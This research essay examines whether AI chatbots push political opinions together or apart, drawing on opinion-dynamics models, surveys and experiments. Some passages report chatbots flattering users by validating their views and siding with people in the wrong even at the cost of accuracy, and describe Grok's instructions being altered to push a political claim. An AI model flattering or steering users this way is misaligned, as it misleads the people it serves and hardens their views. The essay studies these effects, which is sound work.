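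Adding the memory "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the first three sources cited to the right, by about as much as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The equivalent memory for a Democrat had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Without a memory, all six models favoured left-leaning sources, so a small rightward shift may bring a Republican's sources closer to balance. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest shift, from −0.36 to −0.12 on a scale where −1 means only left-leaning sources, and its sources still leaned left.

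A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election had a worse effect. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54 per cent of answers, up from 24 per cent. The three OpenAI models never cited one. Hagar notes that citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it.

### Which chatbots people choose

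Users who choose different chatbots could also be pushed in opposite directions, but this sorting seems weak at present. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, a market-research survey, found that 56 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. The survey is not strong evidence, but it suggests that Republicans and Democrats mostly use the same chatbot.

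Users might separate if chatbots had clearer political identities. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 89 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

If the two aligned camps chose chatbots in these proportions and each chatbot had a pull of 0.1, the threshold in the social compass model would rise from 1 to about 1.05. That is a little under half the rise expected if everyone chose their own side's chatbot. If people chose at random, the threshold would fall slightly, to 0.99. Partisan chatbots therefore make depolarisation harder only to the extent that people choose the one on their own side.

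Trust has begun to diverge by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, even though both parties had rated its models as left-leaning. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), majorities of both parties (59 per cent of Republicans and 63 per cent of Democrats) were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

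The people who run a chatbot can also abruptly change its influence on users. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, such as a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said it would publish the instructions and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

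It is unclear who made the change or why, but it gave many of Grok's users the same push within hours. People noticed because the answers were irrelevant to their questions. A slight change of emphasis in answers about immigration would be much harder to spot. But only a small share of people use Grok, which would limit the effect on the population. If 8 per cent of people felt a pull of 0.02, the average pull across the population would be 0.0016.

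### Flattery

Flattery differs from political slant because a flattering chatbot can harden opinions on every side at once. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Brief conversations with chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

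These results fit the social compass model's link between extreme opinions and conviction, but the experiments did not test whether flattered people then resisted persuasion by others.

One-sided facts made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore be pleasant without hardening opinions, as long as it also presented the facts that favour the other side. But people may not choose such a chatbot. Participants preferred the flattering chatbots and considered them unbiased, while they saw the challenging ones as highly biased. Two opponents could each use a chatbot that supports their own side and think it is neutral.

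Ordinary chatbots often flatter people about personal matters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When people on a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51 per cent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one felt more in the right (by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people considered imagined conflicts. Whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human made no significant difference.

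These quarrels are between individuals, so the results provide little direct evidence about political opinions. The comparison is also between flattery and less supportive advice, so some of the difference could come from the second group becoming less sure of themselves. But willingness to repair a conflict is relevant to social influence as well as conviction, since people who avoid each other can't change each other's minds.

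*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Flattering chatbots made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If people therefore talked to each other less, flattery would lower social influence while raising conviction, and both changes favour polarisation in the social compass model.

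A chatbot may also flatter users more as it gathers information about them. In a study at Penn State, 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Giving the models these earlier conversations made four of the five tested more agreeable, even when this could make their answers less accurate.

### Correction and balance

Some evidence points the other way. Timoneda cites work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which researching issues such as immigration and climate change with a chatbot improved political knowledge as much as using Google did.

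Chatbots can also correct what people believe about their opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans' error about Democrats was 0.24 standard deviations. Talking to a chatbot that represented the other party made both groups more accurate and less hostile.

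People do not necessarily reject balance either. In the ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, approval of answers that presented both sides was less than 10 per cent lower than approval of answers that favoured the rater's own side. That loss seems small enough for a company to accept, although on abortion conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent. Rating a single answer is also different from choosing which chatbot to keep using, and in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues people chose flattering chatbots.

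Only one of these studies looks at a whole community. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ideological divisions on Reddit's largest political forum grew after the release of ChatGPT, while hostility between the sides declined. This is consistent with chatbots giving each side better arguments and politer wording.

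But the study measures slant by comparing the words in people's comments with those of members of Congress, so a chatbot that polished a comment could add partisan vocabulary without changing the commenter's opinion. The forum's users also don't represent the general population, and ChatGPT came out just after the 2022 midterm elections, when political discussion was changing anyway.

### How the evidence compares

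The chatbots' shared slant is their best-documented property. User ratings and survey comparisons both show that their default answers lean left in the United States. It is much less certain that users encounter the same slant, because several systems adjust their answers once they know someone's politics. Even if users did encounter it, the slant would do little to unite aligned camps.

The best-supported way chatbots could affect polarisation is by raising users' conviction. Randomised experiments found that flattery makes political opinions more extreme and more certain, and audits found that some widely used systems side with the user without being told to flatter. In the social compass model, tailored answers that take each user's side have the same effect as higher conviction, so the evidence on personalisation also supports this conclusion.

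Chatbots are therefore more likely than not to be pushing users slightly apart on contested topics. This conclusion is tentative because the political experiments used brief conversations, systems differ widely, and no field trial has measured how ordinary flattery affects political opinions over months. On topics such as vaccines, where these chatbots give nearly everyone the same answer, they are more likely to push users in the same direction.

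## Whether opinion change spreads to other topics and other people

A chatbot that changes someone's mind about a petrol tax might also change their view on military service, or their friends' views. The social compass model assumes both happen. It represents a person's opinions on two topics as a single arrow of fixed length, so neither opinion can change alone. The direction of each person's arrow also influences the direction of everyone else's.

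### Opinions that go together and opinions that change together

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished alignment, which he called static constraint, from dynamic constraint, where a change in one opinion changes another. He thought dynamic constraint was weak among ordinary voters, and that they mostly picked up opinions from other people instead of deriving them from opinions they already held. He had no direct evidence for this, because that would have required changing one opinion and then observing the others.

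Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, used experiments to test whether opinion change on one topic spreads to another. Suppose randomly chosen people read an article that is relevant to topic A but not to topic B. If the article works through a wider belief system, views on both topics should change. If only views on A change, the belief system is not passing the change on. But a change in both views does not show that the belief system passed it on, because the article may have affected each view directly.

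Coppock and Green gave each of 7,706 people either one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian policies on transport, taxation, veterans' health care and banking, and all four criticised government waste or interference. A reader persuaded that the government runs railways badly might well conclude that it also runs hospitals badly. The table gives the average shifts in opinion, measured in standard deviations.

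| Sample | Correlation between opinions on different topics | Shift on the article's topic | Shift on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers (Mechanical Turk) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elites, such as congressional staff and journalists | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Online survey panel (Lucid) | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

The articles changed opinions on their own topics but had almost no effect on opinions about other topics. Of 144 estimated effects on other topics, nine were statistically significant, and none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. No further effects had appeared ten days or a month later. The elites' opinions were more closely aligned across topics than the public's, but a change in one opinion didn't noticeably affect the others.

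The article reported that, across the three samples, the effect on other topics was 1.4 per cent of the direct effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8 to 6 per cent. *Errata*, which corrects nine misstatements in the article, changes the estimate to −1.7 per cent. None of the corrections affects the conclusion. The estimate for elites is much less precise, with an interval from −26 to 26 per cent, so a moderate spread among them remains possible.

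Transport and banking are not obviously connected, so Coppock and Green also tested more closely related topics. They asked whether employers should be allowed to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Adding that the employers had "deeply held religious convictions" raised agreement by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but did not produce a matching change in answers about same-sex marriage or school prayer. This is weaker evidence than the articles provide, because the added words change the question, and people could answer it differently without changing their minds.

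Their third experiment repeated one by Trump and White, in which a graph with a stretched axis made the growth of income inequality look dramatic. After seeing the graph, the share of people who believed inequality had grown rose by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the repeat. If people connected inequality with fairness, they should also have become less inclined to see the economic system as fair. That belief fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the repeat, and neither change was statistically significant.

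The size of the first change partly answers an objection to the other experiments. The people who are easiest to persuade may be those whose opinions are least connected. If so, an experiment that changes average opinion only slightly would not have persuaded anyone with strong dynamic constraint. That is less likely when about a quarter of the sample changes its mind.

### Pointing out the connection

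People who change their opinion on one topic may not change it on a related topic because they don't think of the other topic. Keskintürk's *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* describes a test of this idea with 2,414 Americans. Some saw a graph about income inequality, and others saw an animation about social mobility, which is how easily people move up or down the economic ladder. Half of them then read a sentence saying that some experts see a link between the two subjects.

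Both presentations changed beliefs about their own subject. Neither significantly changed beliefs about the other, even among people who had read the sentence connecting the two. In those groups the estimates were in the expected direction but too imprecise to distinguish a modest effect from none. One sentence about what "some experts" suggest is also a much weaker prompt than a chatbot that argues for the connection for several minutes.

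Keskintürk adds that almost all researchers who run such trials leave them unpublished. If so, the published studies may overstate how often opinion change spreads from one topic to another.

### Cases where change did spread

Some experiments have found that opinion change spreads to related topics. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, first surveyed Americans to estimate which attitudes were closely connected, then tried to change one of them. Their two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 people, covered attitudes to terrorism, crime and banking. Other attitudes also changed, and those more closely connected to the target typically changed more.

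Brandt nevertheless called these secondary changes "not big" in Grossmann's (2022) interview *How we connect our political beliefs*. Persuasion usually has a small effect, and its effect on a related attitude is smaller still. An attitude's other connections can also keep it from changing. These findings are compatible with Coppock and Green's if change spreads weakly to closely related attitudes and hardly at all to distant topics.

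In a field experiment by Broockman and Kalla, doorstep conversations with voters about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. Coppock and Green cite this as an exception to the usual pattern. The two subjects are closely related, and a conversation about prejudice could directly affect opinions on both.

In chatbot trials, opinion change has spread most between conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. In the first study, with 774 participants, belief in that theory fell by 16.8 points out of 100 more than in a control group. Belief in 15 other well-known theories fell by an average of 3.05 points, while it rose by 1.64 in the control group. This difference of 4.7 points is more than a quarter of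 the direct effect, and belief in the other theories was still lower two months later.

The effect can extend to later events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a trial with 789 Americans, held days after an assassination attempt on Donald Trump. A chatbot argued with participants who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt. After a second attempt two months later, these participants were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about it.

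Conspiracy theories are probably a favourable case for finding spread between topics. Many of them rest on the same distrust of official accounts, and the chatbots encouraged critical thinking, which a person can apply to any theory. The conversation may therefore have weakened belief in all the theories directly, rather than weakening one belief that then weakened the others.

### The trade-off in the social compass model

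All these studies looked for consistent change, such as a person becoming more libertarian on several topics at once. In the social compass model, by contrast, each arrow has a fixed length, so a person who becomes more extreme on one topic must become more moderate on the other.

If someone supports both the petrol tax and military service, with an opinion of 0.71 on each, and their support for the tax rises by 0.10, their support for military service must fall by 0.12. For someone who opposes the tax at −0.71 and supports military service at 0.71, the same shift towards the tax raises support for military service by 0.09. Among people who oppose military service, these effects reverse.

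In a cross-cutting population the effects cancel out, so the model predicts no average change on the second topic. An experiment that reports only averages would therefore show no effect on that topic, even if every participant had made the trade-off. More generally, if all camps lie on the diagonals, the average effect on the second topic equals the direct effect multiplied by the negative of the correlation between the topics.

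| Sample in the article experiment | Model's prediction, as a share of the direct effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | −6% | 0.8% | −8% to 9% |
| Elites | −22% | 6.4% | −26% to 26% |
| Online survey panel | 0% | −9.4% | −24% to 5% |

All three predictions fall within the intervals, so the experiments are strong evidence against opinions moving together along ideological lines but barely test the trade-off in the social compass model. Random error in survey answers lowers measured correlations, so the true predictions may be somewhat larger, in which case the result for online workers could count against the model.

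Aligned topics give a clearer test because the effects don't cancel. In the experiment on employers, the correlations between the questions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. With a direct effect of 0.41 points in the larger sample, the model predicts that agreement with the related statements will fall by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. For the three statements that used the same seven-point scale, Coppock and Green measured changes of 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02, with standard errors of about 0.08. These results show no sign of a trade-off, though the changed wording limits what they can show.

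### How strong the link must be

The link between topics could also be weaker than in the social compass model without being absent. One way to represent this is to let an arrow change length while something pulls it back towards a length of 1. Let $p_i$ be the point that represents person $i$'s two current opinions, $u_i$ the point where they started, and $m$ the average of everyone's points:

$$\dot p_i=(u_i-p_i)+\lambda(m-p_i)+k\,(1-|p_i|^2)\,p_i$$

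The first two terms are a continuous version of Friedkin and Johnsen's averaging rule, which treats each topic separately. The last term restores the arrow's length with strength $k$. At $k=0$ the topics move independently, and as $k$ grows without limit the equation becomes the social compass model.

Suppose something pushes a person on a diagonal slightly on one topic, and nobody else influences them. The trade-off changes their opinion on the other topic by $k/(1+k)$ times as much. If $k$ is 1 or less, the pulls on the population balance in only one state, and opinions always settle there, however strong social influence is. With balanced camps, that state is polarised, so the population has no threshold and no hysteresis.

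A value of 1 for $k$ corresponds to a trade-off of one half, so in this version of the model, a jump is possible only if a person's change on one topic leads to an opposite change in strength on the other that is more than half as large. Other ways of loosening the arrow could give a different figure. None of the experiments on political topics has found a link close to that size, and there is no obvious reason why growing support for a petrol tax should weaken someone's support for military service.

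If opinions on different topics move separately, the circle of orientations is the wrong space for modelling them. Each topic needs its own line from "against" to "for", along which people can pass through moderate positions. This completely changes the effect of a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot favours military service with a pull of 0.016, in a cross-cutting population with a social influence of 1.8.

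| | Social compass model | Topics that move separately |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | Four camps at full strength, consensus of 0 | Camps at 0.25 for and against military service |
| With the chatbot | Consensus jumps to 0.86 | Camps at 0.27 and −0.24, average opinion of 0.016 |
| After the chatbot | Consensus stays at 0.86 | Camps return to 0.25 and −0.25 |

The second column uses the equation above with $k=0$. Social influence still reduces polarisation by drawing both camps towards the middle, but only gradually. Aligned and cross-cutting populations respond in the same way.

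The predicted jump for cross-cutting topics therefore currently has little empirical support. Other abrupt changes remain possible, since the bounded-confidence and reinforcement models produce jumps without any link between topics.

### How a chatbot could still change several opinions

The simplest way for a chatbot to move people on several topics is to argue about each one. This requires no dynamic constraint, but it requires a conversation about each topic, and some topics rarely come up. Mentioning a topic more often may not help much. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to estimate how many openings each user would give the chatbot to mention universal basic income. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the chatbot did not persuade the top third more.

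A chatbot could also teach people which opinions belong together. In an experiment that Brandt described to Grossmann, participants read about a farm subsidy policy that they knew nothing about. Some learned that Democrats or Republicans supported it. Those who did liked the policy more if their own party supported it, and they also began to see it as connected to almost all the other political attitudes in the study.

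Party labels may be effective because they connect many opinions. Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, asked people how likely various political positions and identities were to go together. Across four studies, identities such as party membership were more central to people's networks of beliefs than policy opinions were. A chatbot that tells a user "this is the conservative position" might therefore affect their views on several issues, while one that argues for the policy on its merits would probably affect only that issue.

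This would divide Democrats and Republicans on an issue that had not divided them before, because they respond to the same label in opposite ways. It would also align that issue with their existing disagreements.

Pointing out contradictions between people's views may also spread opinion change to other topics. Coppock and Green found that 30 per cent of people in one sample and 24 per cent in another gave conflicting answers about the size of government and spending on education. They told half of these people about the conflict and asked about education again. Among those who preferred a smaller government, support for spending in five other areas was then lower by 0.17 and 0.15 in the two samples, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those who preferred a larger government, the estimates suggested more support for spending but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

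So people can apply a principle across topics when someone prompts them to. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians' opinions are so well aligned because colleagues, journalists and interest groups criticise them whenever they deviate. Most voters rarely face such criticism. A chatbot that remembered its users' opinions and questioned every inconsistency could expose many more people to it, although users might dislike this.

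### From one person to another

If changes rarely spread between topics within a person's mind, something else must align people's opinions across topics. Converse argued that people learn from each other which opinions go together. Brandt describes a related theory by the sociologists Goldberg and Stein, in which people notice which opinions others tend to hold together and then connect their own in the same way. Sets of opinions could then spread through a population even if nobody reasoned from one topic to the next.

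How far a chatbot's influence would spread depends on the strength of social influence, $\lambda$. To express the spread between two people in the model's units, suppose a chatbot changes one person's opinion and a friend with similar views later shifts by a fraction $q$ of that change. If both shifts are small and nobody else influences the friend, the first person's pull on the friend is $q/(1-q)$ relative to the friend's conviction. The table shows how many contacts with this pull a person would need to reach the social compass model's thresholds, if the pulls added up.

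| Friend's shift as a share of the user's | Pull of one contact | Contacts needed for λ = 1 | Contacts needed for λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 19 | 38 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 9 | 18 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 3 | 6 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |

In the study by Takács and colleagues, students moved about a third of the way towards another person's opinion. If social influence in the model were that strong, the last row of the table would apply, and even a small circle of friends would be enough to pass either threshold. But the students answered immediately after seeing the other person's opinion, whereas social influence in the model determines where people's opinions finally settle. If most of the shift fades within days, the lasting influence is much weaker.

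If people attend to one source at a time, as the results of Thompson and colleagues suggest, ten friends would have less than ten times the influence of one. But like-minded friends can also keep a person's opinion from changing, so a small observed shift could hide a stronger influence from the friend whose opinion changed.

The persuasion trials by Hackenburg, Costello, Velez and their colleagues measured only the people who talked to the chatbot, so they provide no data for the first column of the table. Costello and colleagues did ask participants in their second study how they would treat people who still believed the conspiracy theory. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot were more willing to ignore or argue with such people, and to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory.

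These answers are about what people intend to do, and they group together reactions that have opposite effects on $\lambda$. Arguing with a believer gives one person a chance to influence another, while ignoring or unfollowing them removes that chance. If a chatbot changes its users' minds, the effect could therefore spread through their conversations, or the users could lose contact with people who still disagree.

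## Whether polarisation has shifted abruptly before

If real populations have thresholds, surveys that repeat the same questions for decades might show polarisation staying level for years and then changing fast. Something like this happened in the United States, where disagreement on political issues hardly grew between 1988 and 2008, then grew steadily until 2020.

### Two clusters that moved apart

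Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, traced this change through about 35,000 responses to the American National Election Studies. They used 14 questions about economic policy, the position of African Americans, and moral issues such as abortion. For each year, they used the k-means algorithm to divide respondents into two clusters, grouping people whose answers were most alike. The gap between Democrats and Republicans widens when people move to the party that already matches their views, even if nobody changes their mind about an issue. Comparing clusters instead of parties avoids this problem.

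The analysis gives three scores from 0 to 1. Separation is the difference between the two clusters' average answers, averaged over all the questions. Dispersion is how far people's answers lie from their own cluster's average, so a low score means a cohesive cluster. Equality-of-Size is 1 when the clusters are equally large and falls as their sizes become less equal, with an 80–20 split scoring 0.72.

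The table applies these scores to the populations of 100 used earlier, assuming everyone gives the most extreme answer on both the petrol tax and military service.

| | Cross-cutting | Partly aligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Dispersion | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Equality-of-Size | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These populations differ only in alignment, so Separation can double through alignment alone. Separation can't replace the social compass model's degree of consensus, which is 0 in all three populations.

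In the United States, Separation rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, while the other two scores stayed about the same. Americans' views on different topics clearly became more aligned. In 1988, people with generally right-leaning views were not necessarily more restrictive on abortion than people with left-leaning views, but now they usually are. Closer alignment by itself would have lowered Dispersion, so views on individual topics probably moved apart as well.

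Nearly all of the rise in separation came between 2008 and 2020, spread over several surveys rather than in one step. Separation then fell slightly by 2024, but one survey is not enough to show that the rise has ended.

K-means always returns two clusters, so a Separation of 0.36 does not prove that two distinct camps exist. Even if opinions on a single topic were spread evenly from one extreme to the other, the two halves would have a Separation of 0.50.

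The clusters also moved unequally. According to the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards*, the left-leaning cluster became 31.5 per cent more liberal between 1988 and 2024, while the right-leaning one became only 2.8 per cent more conservative. Models in which both camps drive themselves outwards could still produce these figures if the whole population drifted left while the clusters moved equally far from its centre.

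Other countries do not show the same pattern. Young and colleagues applied the method to different questions in 76 countries with at least two surveys between 1999 and 2022. Separation grew by an average of 0.0008 a year, but Dispersion also grew, so they found no clear evidence that polarisation was rising worldwide.

The United States is also unusual in having two clusters of nearly equal size. Less developed countries tend to have a large culturally conservative majority and a small liberal minority. In the social compass model, an imbalance of about 9 per cent was enough to remove the jump in the cross-cutting population. Abrupt depolarisation would therefore be less likely in most of these countries than in an evenly divided one.

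### How aligned American views are now

Ojer, Cárcamo and colleagues (2025), in *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States*, placed 11,614 survey respondents from five election years between 1992 and 2020 on a two-dimensional map. People who gave similar answers to 29 questions lie close together. Unlike the axes of the social compass, the map's axes do not stand for particular topics, and only the distances between people are meaningful. The two coordinates predicted whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for all 29 answers.

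The average Democrat and the average Republican moved further apart over the period, while the distances between racial, income and education groups did not grow. Republicans also moved steadily further from the centre, defined here as each year's average opinion. If that average moves left, people whose views stay the same end up further from it, so this result can be consistent with the finding that the right-leaning cluster barely changed.

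Democrats also became more diverse after 2010. Many now occupy a second dense area of the map, mainly because of stronger views on race and social justice. The average Democratic position falls between the two areas, where there are few Democrats. Ojer, Cárcamo and colleagues conclude that partisan sorting has declined, meaning that a party's supporters are less similar to each other. Young and colleagues conclude that it has increased, meaning that people's party matches their cluster more often. Both can be right if more left-leaning people call themselves Democrats while disagreeing more among themselves.

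Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorts 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions in November 2025. Four groups, together about 38 per cent of the public, are consistently liberal or conservative. The other five hold more mixed views. The largest group, at 18 per cent, leans Democratic and is liberal on economics, but it worries more about crime and more strongly supports immigration restrictions than other mostly Democratic groups.

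Americans' opinions on different topics are partly aligned, and more so than in 1988, so the country resembles neither the two-camp nor the four-camp population. In the social compass model with two topics, polarisation can jump at the threshold if the correlation between the topics is below 0.6, as it is for many pairs of American survey questions. But with many partly aligned topics, the model predicts that polarisation starts gradually. Growing alignment has moved the country further towards the gradual case.

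The typology also casts doubt on the threshold formula's assumption that conviction is unrelated to orientation. The four consistent groups are the most politically engaged, and if they also hold their views more firmly, people with mixed views would respond first. The partly aligned population has camps of 40, 10, 10 and 40. If the small camps have less than a quarter of the large camps' conviction, the model's first consensus forms along the main divide instead of across it, as people with mixed views drift towards one of the large camps.

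### Did more friendships cause a sudden rise?

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, make the most direct claim that a real population crossed a threshold. They argue that polarisation rose abruptly because the number of close social ties per person increased.

Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025) describes two trends its researchers observed. In Pew surveys of Americans, the share with consistently liberal views rose from 14 to 31 per cent between 1999 and 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views from 6 to 16 per cent. In 30 surveys from Europe and the United States, the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. The institute dates the sharp increase in both to between 2008 and 2010.

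The link between the trends comes from a simulation, which Petrova (2026) describes in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division*. Each simulated person holds a set of for-or-against opinions and has a fixed number of contacts, who count as friends if they agree on most topics and as enemies if they don't. People change an opinion when this brings them closer to their friends and further from their enemies, and occasionally at random. With few contacts, the population contains many small groups with different mixtures of views. Above a critical number of contacts, these merge into two large groups with opposite views on everything. Reducing the number of contacts to its earlier level does not undo the split.

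More social contact increases polarisation in the simulation, the opposite of its effect in the social compass model. A chatbot that replaced some close ties would therefore reduce polarisation in the simulation, as it would in the reinforcement model of Baumann and colleagues. In a version of the simulation where 2 per cent of people are influencers with extreme views that never change, polarisation begins at a lower number of contacts but grows gradually. If a chatbot with fixed opinions had a similar effect, it could make polarisation more likely but gradual.

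The data are weak evidence for a threshold. If friendships doubled within two years, polarisation would have risen quickly even if it were simply proportional to them. At a threshold, a small increase in friendships would produce a disproportionate increase in polarisation, and a match in timing can't establish that. The critical number of close contacts is also uncertain. The institute puts it at three to four, and Petrova reports about five.

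The claim that friendships doubled is also doubtful. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026), in *More social interactions, more polarization*, reply that "the evidence is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, agree that the data do not fully justify the claim, and note that other researchers have long discussed a "friendship recession". They suggest that people have gained acquaintances instead, and that looser ties encourage hostility through competition for status. Their evidence comes from networks of Spanish school pupils, so it has limited bearing on national politics.

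Such counts depend heavily on the question. In the American panel described in *Egocentric Social Network Structure, Health, and Pro-Social Behaviors*, people named an average of 4.4 close contacts, of whom 2.2 were friends and the rest mostly family, colleagues and neighbours. Counting all close contacts instead of only friends therefore doubles the average, which is as large a difference as the supposed rise between 2000 and 2024. A change in what surveys counted could produce that whole rise, although these figures do not show that it did.

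Finally, the simulation ends in a polarised state with two nearly uniform groups, and American opinion does not look like that. The Pew figures on consistent views measure alignment, and most people in the new typology still hold mixed views.

### Polarisation that outlasts its cause

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked in *Polarization and tipping points* whether polarisation can become irreversible. Their results come entirely from a simulation of 100 legislators, 50 in each of two parties, who start with random positions on ten issues. A legislator who meets a colleague moves closer to them on the issues if the two are similar enough, and further away if not. Being in the same party counts towards similarity, with a weight that represents the strength of party identity.

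When legislators tolerated most differences, polarisation appeared suddenly once party identity passed a critical strength, and disappeared only when party identity fell far below that strength. When legislators were moderately less tolerant, the parties stayed polarised even if party identity fell to zero, because by then they disagreed on enough issues to keep them apart.

Macy and colleagues also added a common threat as an eleventh issue, on which everyone agreed at first. A threat that was important enough brought the parties together on the other issues, while a minor one became another subject of disagreement. For threats of intermediate importance, the result depended on how polarised the legislators already were, and two runs with identical settings could have opposite outcomes. If a chatbot created agreement on one new issue, that issue might similarly unite people on others or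 become another source of disagreement.

They see hints of this in the partisan conflict over masks during the pandemic, but do not claim that the model predicts real events. A related model, in *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* (2019), does use real votes in the US Congress. Under some settings, it has a tipping point near which a small change after an election can lead to full polarisation or full consensus. The model closely reproduces 60 years of polarisation, but partly by letting the benefit that legislators get from polarisation change over time, and a changing benefit can increase polarisation without any tipping.

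Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, fitted another threshold model to US House elections between 1980 and 2020. They estimate that once both campaigns spend more than about $1.8 million, voters' influence on each other hardly matters and the result reflects the share of voters aligned with each campaign. More campaigns passed that amount in 2018 and 2020. The model also has a range in which the result depends on who already holds the seat (a form of hysteresis). This is evidence about how votes respond to campaign spending, and it doesn't show that opinions on issues changed abruptly.

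### Other explanations for the rise

Any explanation must account for two decades with little change followed by 12 years of growth. Young and colleagues argue that this pattern makes it less likely that permanent features of human psychology, such as tribalism, are the whole cause. Several things did change around 2008.

Party leaders may have given clearer signals about which opinions belong together. David Young, who led the clustering study, favours this explanation. It fits both the growth in alignment and the farm subsidy experiment, where a party label had this effect. If leaders moved apart gradually, their supporters could have followed gradually, with no threshold involved.

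The financial crisis of 2008 is another possible cause, but Separation kept rising long after the crisis. Hysteresis or a different cause could explain that. Across 57 countries, Young and colleagues found that Separation was not significantly related to unemployment, inflation or economic growth. *Country-level instability is related to a stronger perceived climate of polarization* reports a link in 44 countries, but the link is with how much people think voters dislike, distrust and avoid each other.

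Smartphones and social media spread at about the right time to have contributed to the shift. However, countries with more internet users did not have greater Separation, and Ojer, Cárcamo and colleagues cite experiments in which showing Facebook users less like-minded content did not seem to reduce their polarisation. Neither result rules out an effect on society as a whole, because the country comparison mixes very different places and the experiments changed some users' feeds without changing the people around them. Uzoigwe (2026), in *Redefining koinophilia*, proposes urbanisation as a further cause, because people in large cities can more easily find others like themselves.

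Part of the rise could also come from how the surveys were conducted. The American National Election Studies use several interview methods, and if respondents choose more extreme answers on a screen than in front of an interviewer, a shift towards online interviews would look like growing disagreement. Opinions became more spread out in every demographic group in 2016 and especially in 2020, which could reflect either a change of method or a real change in opinion. Young and colleagues consider a large error unlikely because the surveys select people at random. Random selection helps make the sample representative, but it doesn't prevent the interview method from affecting people's answers.

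### Why the surveys cannot show a jump

The clustering study relies almost entirely on presidential election years, so it cannot confirm or refute a jump between 2008 and 2010. If Separation had jumped from 0.22 to 0.36 in a single week of 2010, the surveys of 2008 and 2012 would give the same two numbers as if it had climbed evenly over those four years. Surveys every two years would narrow the gap but still could not distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb between surveys.

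A slow, steady rise in the data does not rule out a threshold either. If each of the 14 topics had jumped in a different year, their average would still have climbed smoothly. Change can also be slow after a threshold is crossed. In the social compass model, at 5 per cent above the threshold, consensus would take about 70 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.3. If a unit is roughly a month, that is nearly six years, and at least one presidential-year survey would take place during the change.

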